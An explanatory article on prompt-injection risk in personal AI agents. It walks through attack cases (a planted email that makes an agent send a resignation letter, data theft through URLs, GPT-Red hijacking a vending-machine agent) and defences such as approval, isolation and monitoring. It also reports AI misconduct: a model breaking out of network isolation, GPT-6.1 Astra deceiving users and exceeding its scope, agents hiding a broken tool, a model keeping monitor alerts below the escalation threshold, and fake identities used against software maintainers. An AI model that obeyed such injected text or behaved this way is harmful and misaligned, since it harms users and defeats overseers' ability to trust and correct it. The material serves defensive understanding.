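Small error rates compound over a long job. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and nothing corrects the failures, a twenty-step job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time and a forty-step job about 67 per cent. Real agents detect some of their errors and retry, but they miss others. Muse spent an hour waiting for an Amazon page that would not load.

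Security software doesn't help much with such mistakes, because the action looks like what the user asked for. Asking the user to approve an action helps only if they can spot the problem. Someone buying shelves would notice a price of £900, but probably not that the shelves are two centimetres too wide. Making mistakes easy to undo is more useful, for example by leaving emails as drafts or buying from shops with free returns.

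### How a planted email works

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as the user's own, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

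This was a demonstration, which OpenAI published after training the agent to resist such attacks. The attacks work because a language model receives the user's request, its own notes and the stranger's email all as text. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the user's words priority, but this is learned behavior and can fail.

The agent can't ignore every instruction in an email either. If a school writes "please return the form by Friday", most parents would want the agent to take notice, even though the request comes from someone other than the user.

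Early attacks were blunt commands, and models have become better at ignoring those. Newer ones resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring, with a plausible to-do list. Further down, it asks for an employee's name and address and says the assistant is fully authorized to submit them. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process.

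Some companies put a filter in front of the agent to catch hostile text. OpenAI says such filters usually miss these more developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. In this example, it would have to determine whether there was a restructuring.

### Private data, outside content and the power to send

An attacker can steal information through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads something the attacker wrote, and can send data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything may write a misleading summary, but it can't leak a tax return.

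An agent can send out a user's data without writing an email, because a web address can carry information. If the agent opens a link with the user's phone number at the end, whoever runs the site receives the number.

If an agent can pay bills or delete files, hostile text can cause harm even when the agent has no access to secret information.

Personal agents are useful because they combine these abilities. To get a refund on a television, a dot has to find the receipt, read the shop's website and submit a form. OpenAI separates the abilities by making a dot's connections read-only while the dot looks for ways to help, but it generally needs all three again once it has a job to do.

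### Training against an artificial attacker

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection by attacking them with another model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this attacker, which the company keeps separate from the models it releases. GPT-Red controls one part of a simulated task, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and earns a reward if it makes the defending model fail. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

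When OpenAI recreated an existing prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order.

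This training has made a large difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the generation before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later published the results for Astra and dots, including a test by the security company Gray Swan:

| Test | Design | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | The person typing tries to override the developer's rules | 0.05% of attempts succeeded | 0.01% |
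| Indirect attacks | GPT-Red plants a message in material the agent reads | 3.77% of attempts succeeded | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks | 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools | 27.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Dots with a full inbox | 100 simulated inboxes, each with 334 harmless and 166 hostile emails | – | None of 16,600 hostile emails succeeded |
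| Dots and a persistent attacker | GPT-Red rewrites an email after each failure, in 100 separate series | – | None of 2,638 attempts succeeded |

These figures do not measure the chance that somebody will rob a particular user. GPT-Red is a much more capable attacker than most people would face, and the tests of the models leave out some of the protections in the finished products. But criminals can send email in bulk. If an attack with a 0.21 per cent success rate reached a million agents and nothing else stopped it, it would succeed about 2,100 times.

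The two zeros for dots are impressive, but the true failure rates may be higher. In one test, a third of the emails in each inbox were attacks, and a dot that has already met several may be more suspicious of the next. Counting 100 inboxes is therefore safer than counting 16,600 emails, and with no failures in 100, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The other test gives the dot a fresh start each time, which avoids this problem, but it also has only 100 independent series.

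Both tests also used GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so Astra may resist GPT-Red's attacks but still be vulnerable to others. Gray Swan's result is useful because it comes from outside OpenAI, and its attacks still had an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. But Gray Swan tested the model before dots came out, so its figure doesn't reflect the effect of the rules and checks that OpenAI added for them.

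An earlier perfect score is another reason for caution. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on a test of known attacks through connectors, up from 0.649 for GPT-5.1. Yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. The test had become too easy, and OpenAI has since retired it.

People also tried to hijack dots by hand, posing as colleagues, online marketplaces and other agents. Several tried to get sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings, and all of those attempts failed. The remaining weaknesses were often hard to reproduce, and exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques spread over several apps.

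Dots no longer use Astra for everything and now rely on smaller models for some work, but the GPT-5.6 results suggest that smaller models aren't necessarily easier to fool. In the indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.32 per cent of the time against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the cheapest of the three. Both rates were slightly lower than the rate against Sol.

### What the other defences miss

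Because training can't guarantee that an agent won't be deceived, developers also limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who is allowed to give refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps refunds.

One such limit, a ChatGPT feature called Safe Url, controls where information can go. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer and tell the agent to find another way. This is a good defence against the link containing a phone number. It would not have stopped the resignation letter, because the letter contained no secret and went to the user's own chief executive.

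Requiring the user's approval guards against more kinds of harm. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, first without a written policy on when to ask the user and then with one. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's overall rate was already low, and fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

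The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3 per cent without it and 4.5 per cent with it. One reason is probably that a leak is harder than a purchase to recognize as something that needs permission, since it may be just one extra paragraph in an email the user asked for. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use. In a harder version of the test, dots had severe failures in 0.84 per cent of cases.

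Approval also depends on the user reading the request. If an agent asks 20 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, a harmful request arrives about every 50 days, after the user has approved roughly a thousand harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. OpenAI advises users to check that each action is correct and that the information is appropriate to share. This is sensible advice, but most people don't have the patience to follow it. The companies can help by putting the recipient and any attached information where the user will see them.

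Muse's sealed compartment and a dot's separate computer isolate the agent, which protects other people and systems if it is hijacked. But the user has also connected the agent to a mailbox and bank account outside that machine, so it can still send a disastrous email through an authorized connector.

Isolating a model from the internet can also fail. *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced systems after a model that was supposed to have no internet access found and exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot.

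The last defence is monitoring, in which other software tracks the agent's actions and can pause it. Monitoring can catch behaviour that neither the user nor the approval policy foresaw, though sometimes too late to stop the agent from sending an email. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, but says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and reveals less in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its production monitor, the model sometimes kept an alert below the level at which the security team is called in. A stricter monitor with access to every action as well as the reasoning caught nearly everything.

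Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because a company that can't read a user's data can't easily watch the agent for problems. If Meta releases the encrypted version of Muse it has promised, the monitor will presumably have to run inside the protected computer, and Meta's staff will see much less of what it detects.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Jain told the BBC that it occasionally misled users about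 its activities or acted without approval, according to Kitson.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the problems appeared in internal testing, where the "users" the model tried to deceive were OpenAI's researchers, not the public. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and the other of reporting what it had done.

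These faults are serious in any model, but especially in one meant for agents, because people who delegate a job don't watch each step and rely on the agent's report to decide whether to check further. An agent that exceeds its instructions and reports it, like the OpenClaw assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, at least gives its user a chance to put things right.

Misreporting can be very common even in a released model. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final answer 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate was between 2.5 and 3.3 per cent when OpenAI gave it the kind of time budget that dots use. The test leaves out an instruction against deception that OpenAI's own products include, so ordinary users should have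 seen less misreporting. Still, someone who asked Sol for the current price of a flight might have received an old one with no warning.

OpenAI deserves some credit for withholding a nearly finished model. Gangwar writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help, which would have made it attractive for dots.

The decision also shows that newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, although the rates were low. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse again. Users who come to trust an agent over several months are partly trusting its model, which the company may replace overnight. Grok Bot's model can even change from one request to the next.

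OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorized target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering results from independent evaluators. In the evaluators' simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack the maintainers of widely used free software. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the findings come from OpenAI's own system card. They suggest that the model's good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

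### What has gone wrong outside the laboratory

Most of the trouble users have reported with personal agents has not involved attackers. Instinct's early testers complained about an unapproved email and retained data, and SpaceXAI's coding agent uploaded more code than it needed. Muse's hour at Amazon was probably an error rather than deception, although users can't easily tell a confused progress report from a deliberately false one.

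OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT are attempts to extract secret information from a conversation and send it to somebody else, and that the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows about. Other attacks may go undetected, because users will notice if an agent deletes their photos but may never find out if it leaks their address. The small number of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe from prompt injection, though it is better evidence that they don't often cause obvious disasters.

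Comparing the products by their published failures would also be unfair to OpenAI, which has released detailed results for dots, including bad ones, while Meta and SpaceXAI have said more about how their defences work than about how often they fail. Meta's bounty for hijacking Muse is a useful test, but an unclaimed reward could mean that the defences are strong or that few capable people have tried.

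### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Later results support that hope. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded about 94 per cent less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released less than two months earlier.

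The comparison with scams understates the risk. People tolerate card fraud largely because banks can cancel a payment and refund the victim, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical letter once a stranger has read it. A trick that fools one agent also works on many copies of the same model, whereas a fraudster has to fool people one at a time.

Users can lower their risk by making narrower requests. OpenAI advises against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad permission makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Consistent with this advice, the restructuring email worked on a broad request, and many of the remaining attacks on dots needed a permissive user.

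But a personal agent is worth having because it can take broad requests. Nine months after giving that advice, OpenAI introduced dots as agents "built to handle everything". A reasonable compromise is to let an agent read widely but act only on named tasks, and to keep it away from accounts where a single mistake would be hard to reverse. The user loses some convenience, mainly on tasks where an error would do the most harm.
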